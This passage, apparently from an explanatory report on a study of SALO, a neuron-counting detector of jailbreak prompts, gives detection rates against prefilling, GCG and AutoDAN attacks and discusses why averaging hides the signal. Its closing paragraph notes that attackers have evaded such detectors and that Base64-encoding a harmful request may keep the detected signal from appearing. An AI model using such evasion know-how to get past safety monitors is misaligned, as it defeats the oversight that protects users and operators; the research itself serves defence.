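| No attack | 93.4% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Prefilling | 87.3% | 98.8% | 68.1% | 99.4% |
| GCG | 64.2% | 85.4% | 71.0% | 96.5% |
| AutoDAN | 98.8% | 100.0% | 32.0% | 98.8% |

On a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did nearly as well as SALO. Averaging over tokens instead of keeping the strongest response cut SALO's detection of AutoDAN on Llama-3.1 from 100% to 0%. This suggests that the averaging in the study by Ren and colleagues could also hide a local signal. A detector that measured how far the last token's activations pointed in a fixed "harmful" direction caught less than 1% of GCG prompts. But the detectors that count neurons caught most GCG prompts from the last token, so that token contains useful information.

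These results are stronger evidence against the template explanation than the earlier ones, because SALO had seen neither the attacks nor their templates. It seems to recognise the harmful request within a jailbreak prompt, since it also flags harmful requests with no attack. Unlike a detector that flags unfamiliar states, SALO learns from labelled examples of harm, so its success is little evidence of whether jailbreaks are unusual compared with the training data.

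Hu and colleagues expect far fewer than 10% false alarms on everyday prompts, but they don't report a measurement. Attackers have also evaded detectors of this kind. SALO depends on the model understanding the request. If someone encodes a harmful request in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and the model can't decode it, the signal SALO detects may never appear.
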